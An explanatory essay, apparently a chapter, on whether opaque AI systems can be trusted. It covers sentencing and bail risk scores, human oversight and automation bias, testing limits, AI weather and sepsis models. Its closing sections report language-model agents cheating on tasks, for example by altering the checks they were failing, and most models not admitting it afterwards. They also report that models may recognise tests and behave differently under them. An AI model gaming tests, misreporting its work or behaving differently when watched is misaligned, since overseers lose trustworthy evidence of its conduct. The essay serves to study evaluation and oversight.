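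The scientists do need such simulations to work out what the images mean, for example to estimate a black hole's mass. They compared simulations of the hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, with 11 facts from observations. No simulation matched all 11, although six seemed to until the scientists ran them for longer. The mismatch might come from missing physics, a wrong measurement or a numerical fault, and nobody can yet tell which.

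A machine-learning method called PRIMO uses these simulations to make the images themselves. It learned from 30,720 simulated pictures and used them to fill gaps in the telescope's data, producing an image of another black hole, M87*, that was about twice as sharp. Some of the detail in that image is finer than the telescope can resolve and comes from patterns in the simulations. Comparing that detail with more simulations of the same kind would be a poor check, because they could all share the same mistake.

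The danger is smaller for M87* than it would be for Sagittarius A*, because many simulations match the observations of M87*, and PRIMO could still reconstruct images after researchers trained it on quite different patterns. In cosmology, a network trained on one set of simulations estimated the universe's matter content to within 10 percent from a single simulated galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set. Researchers who had tested it only on the first set would have thought it worked.

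*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* proposes conditions for trusting opaque methods in this field. Astronomers should train them on varied examples, keep track of possible biases, and try them first on objects already studied with other methods. For anything new, the results should agree with those of independent methods.

These conditions allow astronomers to stop checking every result once the methods have agreed often enough. If they had to keep checking every result, machine learning would save them little time. They need faster methods because an image from the 2018 observations of M87* was not published until 2024, and planned telescopes will collect much more data.

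### More ideas than anyone can test

Many scientists already have more ideas than they can check. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of good ideas is not bad in itself. But a growing backlog weakens the argument that opacity is harmless because someone will check the results.

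Suppose a network proposes 1,000 possible drugs a month and a laboratory can test 20. The laboratory will probably test the 20 that the network scores highest, so the scores determine which 980 go untested. If the network consistently underrates one type of drug, the laboratory may not notice. Setting aside a few tests for low-scoring drugs would help, although it would leave fewer for the most promising ones.

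The laboratory might also start to believe high-scoring ideas without testing them, and so treat the network's output as evidence. Even in mathematics, where checking takes few resources, people fall behind. A month after OpenAI released its papers, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet fully checked many of them.

### When an exploratory role contains the risk

An exploratory role can keep a system's opacity from doing much harm under four conditions:

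1. People check its suggestions against evidence that does not come from the system or share its sources.
2. They have some way to discover what it missed.
3. They keep what it rejected, or can get it back.
4. They have enough time and money to check every suggestion before relying on it.

Researchers who run a network over a hospital's old X-rays and then check the medical records can meet all of these conditions. Doctors wrote the records without seeing the network's scores, and the records show which patients with low scores later fell ill. The X-rays stay in the archive, and the researchers can limit the study to as many records as they have time to read.

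If the hospital then deleted every low-scoring film to save storage, it would break the third condition, and nobody could re-examine those films if a patient later fell ill. Even if the staff still called the network a research tool, its scores would determine which evidence was destroyed, so the hospital should require the same proof of reliability as for any other system used to make decisions.

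## Whether advice leaves the decision with a person

Researchers who run a network over old X-rays can check its suggestions against medical records. A radiologist who uses a network for advice on a new patient has no such records yet, so her own judgement is the main protection against its mistakes. That protection fails if she misjudges which suggestions to accept.

### A secret score at a sentencing

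Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with three COMPAS scores, all indicating a high risk of reoffending. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison. The judge still cited them, along with the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

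Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check how the program had reached its scores. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), he could read 21 questions about his past, with the answers, and point out any mistakes. But Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated how it weighed each factor and calculated the scores as trade secrets. Even the lawyers disagreed about how the program used his sex, as Loomis believed that being male counted against him, while the state believed that the program compared men only with other men.

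The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report with a score must warn the judge that:

- the method is secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
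- some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population;
- Northpointe designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had given the scores "little or no weight" and said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. He had used them only to confirm his own assessment. But a score can confirm a judge's view only if a different score would have made him reconsider. So either the judge had no use for the scores, or a low score could have changed his mind and a secret calculation helped to keep Loomis in prison.

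Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. A judge may find it hard to tell which she has done. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and they had refused Northpointe's offer of a written explanation.

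The warnings are also hard to apply. A judge who learns that COMPAS may overstate some defendants' risk still does not know whether it has done so for the man in front of her.

### What judges do with risk scores

Researchers have studied how judges use a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It rates the risk that a person who has been arrested will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and another formula turns the ratings into a bail recommendation. The PSA is much less opaque than COMPAS because it uses only age and eight facts about criminal history, and the judge can see all nine.

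In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officers saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings between 2017 and 2019. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) and found that the officers' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5 percent of the time when they saw it and 69.9 percent when they did not. Seeing it did not make their decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the officers made, mainly because more people who would have caused no trouble would have had to post cash bail.

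*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the trial's final results. Among people with the second-highest rating for new crime, officers released 45 percent without cash bail when they saw the PSA and 58 percent when they did not. But across all cases, new criminal activity followed in 28 percent with the PSA and 27 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

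Griffin and colleagues suspect that the PSA was poor at telling high-risk people from low-risk ones. They also estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 percent of those arrested. If that estimate is right, even perfect advice about bail would have reduced crime very little, so the trial is weak evidence about whether people can use good advice.

Judges in Utah disagreed with the PSA far more often. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in which judges worked from written files and never met the defendant. When the PSA recommended release, judges demanded cash bail about 80 percent of the time if they could not see the recommendation and about 72 percent of the time if they could.

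Virginia gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response, but the study detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review this research and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with no sign that judges rely on them too much. But a recommendation can influence a judge even if she learns nothing from it. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases with and without recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who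 follows a recommendation can expect less blame if the defendant reoffends.

These findings may not apply to neural networks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in use for predicting crime. Most tools that judges use are simple formulas based on facts such as age and past convictions, which a judge can weigh for herself. When a neural network responds to patterns a radiologist cannot see, she cannot weigh them herself, so she may trust the network too much or ignore it.

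### The arithmetic of oversight

Overruling a system often does not mean that oversight is working. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer looks at each one and can reverse it. If she reverses an error, she corrects it, and if she reverses a correct answer, she creates an error. When E of N decisions are wrong, and she reverses a share a of the errors and a share b of the correct answers, the number of errors left is

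E(1 − a) + (N − E)b.

| Share of errors she reverses | Share of correct answers she reverses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100 |
| 40% | 5% | 60 + 45 = 105 |
| 60% | 2% | 40 + 18 = 58 |
| 10% | 10% | 90 + 90 = 180 |

The reviewer who catches 40 percent of the errors is eight times as likely to reverse an error as a correct answer, yet she leaves more errors than the system alone. The system gives nine correct answers for every error, so to leave fewer errors than it does, she must be more than nine times as likely to reverse an error as a correct answer, which means more than half of her reversals must be right.

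As a system becomes more accurate, it gets harder for a reviewer to improve on its decisions by reversing some of them. If the system made only 10 errors in 1,000 decisions, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely to reverse an error as a correct answer in order to correct more errors than she introduced.

The reviewer in the last row reverses decisions at random. If she reversed the same number but chose only the wrong ones, she would remove every error. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with about 10 percent of COMPAS scores, but we can't tell from that figure alone whether their disagreement helps.

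The formula gives every error the same weight, as an overall accuracy figure does. A reviewer who leaves 105 errors could still be useful if she finds missed tumours and the errors she adds only lead to needless scans.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how well bail judges in a large American city choose when to overrule a risk score. They estimated what would have happened if each judge had released the same share of defendants but chosen them by the score alone. Holding the share constant matters because a lenient judge will see more people miss court or reoffend, however skilled she is.

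For 90 percent of the judges, overruling the score led to more missed court dates and new arrests. Nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overruled it at random. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the score. They had no more experience than their colleagues, but they made better use of information that the program lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

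These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. They also differ from the results in Dane County, where the officers did better than the PSA. A court therefore cannot assume that either a person or a program should always make the final decision. It has to find out how often its own judges are right when they overrule its tool.

### Whether people can recognise a system's errors

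A reviewer may catch an error because she has information that the system lacks, as the best judges did. Otherwise she has to notice a flaw in its reasoning, which is difficult if she cannot follow it. Developers often offer post-hoc explanations to help.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), published in the medical journal *JAMA*. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without advice, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Each clinician then diagnosed some cases with advice from a standard model and others with advice from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half also saw highlighted areas on the X-ray that were supposed to explain the model's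 answer.

| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations | Change in accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations made little difference when the model was biased, which is when clinicians most needed help seeing that something was wrong. Chance could account for the small improvement. The experiment tested only highlighted images, so other kinds of explanation may work better.

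Automation bias affects experienced people too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated about 82 percent of the X-rays correctly when the suggested rating was right, but about 46 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80 percent to about 20 percent.

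*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combines the results of 106 experiments. People who worked with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average they did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose between options, while tasks such as writing showed gains.

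People and AI systems together tended to do best when people alone were better than the system. In one experiment, people identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly, an AI system 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In another, which tested whether they could spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the system's advice.

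In experiments, adding a person most often reduced accuracy when the system was better than the people using it. Organisations usually have most to gain from such systems, so this is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to confine accurate but opaque systems to advice. But most of the experiments used older systems and people who had little practice with them, so they do not show what a trained team could achieve.

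People may also lose the skills they need for oversight. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Even so, a hospital that counts on its doctors to catch a network's errors should test them regularly without it.

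Attention matters as well as skill. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied recruiters who worked with AI of different quality. Those with a lower-quality system learned to work with it better and improved their performance, and experienced recruiters drove this effect. Hospitals could keep radiologists alert without using a worse network by asking them to record their own opinion before they see the score.

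### Arrangements that have worked

Recent medical studies show that people and AI can do well together when the work is organised differently. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, an AI system scored one group's breast X-rays for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these X-rays, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every X-ray without AI.

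In results published in 2025, screening detected 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, with 44 percent less reading for radiologists and almost no increase in false alarms. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, so the reduced workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

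The system did more than give advice, because its score also determined how many radiologists read each X-ray. But at least one radiologist read every X-ray, and the women most likely to have cancer got extra attention. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added.

Another approach is to have the system check a person's decisions. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on a language model that reviewed clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the system made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinician forms her own view before she sees a warning, so she is less likely simply to follow the system, though she still has to recognise false warnings.

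These studies weaken the claim that human oversight cannot work. They support particular arrangements researchers have tested, but give little reason to trust a procedure in which an official reads a score and presses "approve".

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Many laws require a person to oversee an automated system. Ben Green examines 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a program that nobody should use and then blame the official assigned to oversee it when the program fails.

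The Loomis case supports this argument. The court did not understand COMPAS, and nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin. Green would have wanted evidence before judges used it, but the court allowed them to consider the scores, largely because a judge would make the final decision.

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that research supports the agency's proposed form of oversight. The public would review this case before the agency could use the system. This would be slow, but if the oversight did not work, the agency would find out before anyone was harmed.

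Other writers think that better rules can make oversight effective. The Defender of Rights, a French public body that protects people's rights in their dealings with the state, collects several proposals in its report *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). A reviewer needs the authority to change the result and the skill, time and information to examine it. The legal scholar Winston Maxwell adds that the reviewer must know the system's limits and consider whether the case is unusual. The report also recommends stating in advance how tasks will be divided between the person and the computer, and it mentions tests of whether the person's part is effective.

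An agency could run such a test by mixing cases with known answers into an official's ordinary work. It would then know what share of the system's errors she corrects and what share of its correct answers she changes to wrong ones, the two figures needed for the arithmetic.

Green and the defenders of oversight both want evidence that a reviewer can oversee the system effectively, so they disagree less than they seem to. Maxwell's condition is hard to meet in full when a system is opaque, because a reviewer can learn only the limits that tests have revealed. Sometimes no training would be enough, as in Wood and Rebera's example of high-speed financial trading, where no person could intervene in time.

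### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so organisations have a reason to describe their systems as advisory. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited their ability to avoid the restriction this way, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's ability to repay debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The company argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

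The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Defender of Rights explains that a narrower reading would have left a gap in people's protection, because the rules on automated decisions would not have covered the score even though it largely settled the outcome.

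The ruling's test depends on what happens in practice, whatever an organisation calls its system. A judge who refused probation whenever a COMPAS score was high would be drawing strongly on it, unlike a judge who gave the score little or no weight.

The Defender of Rights asks the same question about French public services. French law sets extra conditions for decisions that are fully rather than partly automated. Fully automated decisions may not use sensitive data such as health records, for example, and the Constitutional Council has ruled that they may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without oversight. An agency can avoid these conditions if a person takes part in the decision, but the Defender of Rights insists that this involvement must be more than a "token gesture". If an official always confirms the result without checking it, the decision counts as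 fully automated.

One complaint concerned Affelnet, a program that helps allocate school places. In 2021 it rejected every choice made by a girl with good marks, because her file showed 0.000 points for her school assessments. A committee was supposed to assist with these decisions, but nobody had questioned the zero. The mistake emerged only when her parents asked to see the data. The Defender of Rights found no evidence that the committee had played any part, and suspects that the problem is widespread.

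Anyone who looked at the file could have seen the zero, so opacity was not why the committee missed this error. Making a system easier to read does little good if nobody has the time or duty to read it.

The number of cases can make careful review impossible. In 2018 the Paris 1 university received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and admissions boards have about a month to rank applicants. One person working seven hours a day for 20 days would have 34 seconds for each application. A team of ten would have less than six minutes for each, if only one member read it. The Defender of Rights does not blame the boards, which face a partly impossible task and may have no choice but to use an algorithm.

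Officials also have a personal reason to agree with a machine. Maxwell points out that an official may have to explain to her manager why she rejected a recommendation, but not why she accepted one. An agency could remove this incentive by requiring reasons in both cases, though that would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treats a very high rate of agreement with a machine as a sign of automation bias. The Defender of Rights recognises that this rate can mislead. In Dane County, officers agreed with the PSA in about 70 percent of cases when they had not seen it and 75 percent when they had, so the second figure does not mean that the PSA determined three-quarters of their decisions. To measure a system's influence, an agency has to hide its output in some cases and compare those decisions with the rest.

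The legal scholar Liane Huttner has proposed a test under which an agency must treat a decision as fully automated if the algorithm's output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision without further judgement. The test does not require measuring what officials do. A ranked list of applicants would probably meet it. A credit score might not, since someone has to decide which scores are too low.

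Huttner's test is easier to apply in advance than the SCHUFA ruling, but it could miss a bank that refuses everyone with a poor score, which the ruling would cover. It could also classify a decision as automated even when an official had reviewed it thoroughly. An agency could use Huttner's test when it buys a system, then check how strongly its staff draw on the output once the system is in use.

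## Whether testing can replace understanding

If officials mostly accept a system's recommendations, the people affected depend on its accuracy. Testers can measure that accuracy without following any step of the computation. A good result is stronger evidence when they have tried more cases and when those cases more closely resemble future ones.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital tests a network on 300 X-rays that show tumours, and the network finds every one. It may still miss tumours in future. If it fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set an upper bound at the failure rate that would make a clean record only 5 percent likely:

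(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

For 300 X-rays, the bound is 1 percent. A network that missed one tumour in 100 would still have about one chance in 20 of passing the test.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because it has not yet gone wrong. Drug regulators apply it to side effects that nobody saw in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The rule gives only an upper bound, so the true rate may be far lower.

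Very low failure rates take a lot of testing to prove. To show that a network fails less than once in a million cases, testers need about three million trials without a failure. A hospital that reads 300 films a day would need more than 27 years to run that many. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If the manufacturer retrained the network during that time, nobody could be sure that the earlier trials still counted.

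The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- The trials resemble future use. Films from one scanner may say little about films from another.
- Errors are independent. If 3,000 films come from only 30 patients, they are worth far fewer than 3,000 trials.
- The system behaves the same way in tests as in use.
- Someone would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked.

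Understanding a system can reduce the amount of testing it needs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses how to include prior knowledge in the calculation. One way is to count it as trials already passed without a failure. If engineers knew enough about a brake to count a million trials that way, they would need only two million more. People usually know much less in advance about a neural network.

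### How learned weather forecasts work and how well they do

Weather forecasting is well suited to testing because forecasters soon find out whether they were right. In a traditional forecast, a supercomputer solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move around the globe. Newer systems use a neural network that contains none of these equations.

*Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) describes AIFS, the network run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AIFS takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and calculates the state six hours from now. It then uses the result as the next starting point, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. ECMWF trained it mainly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics model. AIFS therefore still depends on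 physics-based modelling for its training data, and also for the starting state of each forecast.

ECMWF put AIFS into operation in February 2025. In July 2025 it added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of possible weather. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier, 2026) reports that AIFS's errors several days ahead were typically 5 to 15 percent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics model. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones much better, but tended to underestimate their strength. A second version, launched in May 2026, also forecasts waves and snow cover.

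The US weather agency, NOAA, introduced its own learned models in December 2025. One of them uses 0.3 percent of the computing power its physics-based counterpart needs. Like AIFS, it gave more accurate forecasts of where cyclones would go but less accurate forecasts of their strength. NOAA also combines 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics-based ones, and NOAA (2025) found that the combination beat either group alone on most major measures.

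Despite its good record, AIFS began to predict rain at certain places after it went into operation, including one in the English Fens and another in southern Mongolia, even under clear skies. The predicted amounts were usually 1 or 2 millimetres a day but could reach 25. According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the network had learned a false connection between wet soil and rain. Pinnington explains that the fault appeared when an upgrade to the physics model changed the soil data that AIFS received.

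The earlier tests had not revealed the fault because the inputs changed after those tests. Forecasters could notice it quickly because rain without clouds looks wrong on a map. To repair it, engineers had to find out what the network had learned about soil, but not understand the rest of the network. They retrained it with soil moisture counting 100 times less, and the false rain disappeared.

ECMWF later tested its learned ensemble on data from the next planned upgrade to the physics model, and the ensemble did worse. ECMWF therefore retuned the ensemble and replaced both systems on the same day.

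### Storms and heat beyond the training data

Average scores may be a poor guide to performance on the rare events that matter most. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a network called FourCastNet on different data. They removed all periods with tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 or above from one version's training data, then tested that version on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

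This version forecast ordinary weather about as well as a version trained on all the data, but it could not forecast the strongest storms. Stronger storms have lower central pressure. The pressure in the Category 5 storms fell below 970 hectopascals, but the network's forecasts barely went below 980. When it started from a storm that was already very strong, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its output gave no sign that these forecasts were unreliable, so a city could have prepared for a moderate hurricane when a devastating one was coming.

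Other versions were trained on strong storms from some oceans, but not from either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, depending on the version. They did much better on strong storms in the ocean left out. A network may therefore handle an event that is new to one region if it has learned from similar events elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how newer models handle records. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested several learned models on heat, cold and wind that exceeded local records set between 1979 and 2017. ECMWF's physics model had smaller errors at almost every forecast length. The learned models underestimated record heat, and they did so by more when the heat broke the record by a wider margin. The test included 162,751 heat records for 2020 alone, but these were far from independent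 trials because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) reply that the comparison was unfair. Suppose a town's record is 40 degrees and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42. A network trained to minimise squared errors will forecast the average, 39, so it will not predict a record. A single run of a physics model will show one possible outcome, which may be 42.

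Wessel and colleagues instead compared ensembles, using weather from 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble. For Google's learned model WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 percent. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9 to 16 percent, but WeatherNext 2 still did better on measures that also account for false alarms.

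Which model performs best can depend on the measure used. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the physics model tended to do best when they looked only at occasions when a record occurred, but the learned models generally did better when false alarms counted too. One common measure can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss, which may not suit a city that would rather cancel a concert than leave people in a flood. So even a test that ignores how a system works requires someone to judge which mistakes matter most.

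*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI model WeatherNext 2 located cyclones better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but that it still tended to underestimate their strongest winds. This is a good reason to keep both kinds of model, as ECMWF intends to do. If the models disagree about an approaching hurricane, forecasters at least know to be cautious.

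### Climate projections

A centre that issues two weather forecasts a day can check more than 700 of them in about a year, but a scientist who projects the average climate of the 2060s can check that projection only once, after people have made decisions based on it. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) notes that climate models must also handle conditions that nobody has observed.

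More past data cannot fully solve this problem. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) points out that developers train a learned climate model on one period and use it for a future that differs from that period. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, think it is probably infeasible to learn from observations alone how the climate will respond to new conditions. They want models to treat influences such as greenhouse gases and land use as separate inputs, so that scientists can change one at a time. Otherwise a network might attribute warming to something that merely coincided with it. They also want developers to test models on conditions outside the training data.

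*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* describes such a test. The researchers trained a network to imitate a simulated ocean, then tested it on a simulation of the climate about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was slightly different. The network reproduced both the ocean's average response and measures of its variability. However, the researchers compared it with another simulation, so the result shows that the network imitates the simulation well, but the real ocean may behave differently.

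Predictions from physics-based climate models take just as long to check, and the models' accumulated fixes make them hard to understand. But scientists know that energy will still be conserved in a warmer world, so even a partial understanding of a model built on that principle gives them some reason to trust it before its predictions can be tested.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals get results within days, but these can be misleading. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software to hospitals, developed a model that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model scored only 0.63 in this test. It missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for 18 percent of all patients.

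*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across several independent tests. A hospital that relied on the best result could have badly misjudged how well the model worked for its own patients.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the original version as a regression with fixed weights, a fairly simple kind of model, so complexity did not cause its poor performance. The second version, released in November 2022, combines many decision trees and trains on each hospital's own patients. It is harder to interpret but seems to work better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems.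 Local training probably helped, because it makes the training cases more like future ones. The two versions were tested on different patients, so the tests do not show how much it helped.

The newer version still produced many false alarms, and its performance varied widely between hospitals. Even a model with a high AUC can produce many false alarms when an illness is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis and a model detects 40 of them. If it also raises an alarm for a tenth of the other 950, staff will receive 95 false alarms. Fewer than a third of all alarms will then be correct, and nurses may start to ignore them.

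Treatment also makes the model's record difficult to interpret, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. If a nurse responds to an alarm and antibiotics stop the infection, the patient may never develop sepsis, so the records show a false alarm. The records can also make the model look better than it is. The second version's inputs include the medicines a patient has received, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspects an infection. Many studies judge such models by the highest score during a patient's stay, even though that score may come too late to help the patient.

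A hospital can deal with some of these problems by testing the model on its own patients and counting only alarms that come before treatment. To learn whether the alarms help, it would have to compare the health of patients whose doctors receive them with that of similar patients whose doctors do not. These tests require people to understand how the hospital's records came about, but not to read the decision trees.

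### How often language-model agents cheat

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of steps, such as searching the web, editing files and running code. Companies already give agents long tasks, although people can follow very little of what happens inside the agents. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best agents could do passable work on about 20 percent of a set of freelance projects, up from 2.5 percent a year earlier.

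An agent can pass a test without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might change the check that the program was failing. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that measures how often agents cheat. Gray Swan also does private work for AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates across 25 scenarios as 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Opacity alone cannot explain these differences, because all of the models are large neural networks that nobody fully understands. A buyer can learn something important from the test without looking inside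 any of them.

Even the lowest rate is too high for some uses. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan recommends aiming for a rate of almost zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat each day. An agent that cheats at 0.8 percent of opportunities has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100.

Running the same scenarios more often would measure these rates more precisely, but would not show how an agent behaves in other situations. Suppose an agent never cheated in the 25 scenarios, however often Gray Swan repeated them. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations it will meet, it could still cheat in up to about 12 percent of those situations, according to the 3/n rule.

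Other tests give different figures. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 percent of the time on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several older models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 9.1 percent for Claude 4.7 Opus to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. Most models would not admit afterwards that they had done anything wrong. Because the rates differ between tests, a company cannot take any one of them as the rate for its own work.

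Cheating also makes tests of ability less reliable. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. If testers do not notice, they will count a failure as a success, and a model that cheats more skilfully will have a better record.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead if a system behaves differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the high emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

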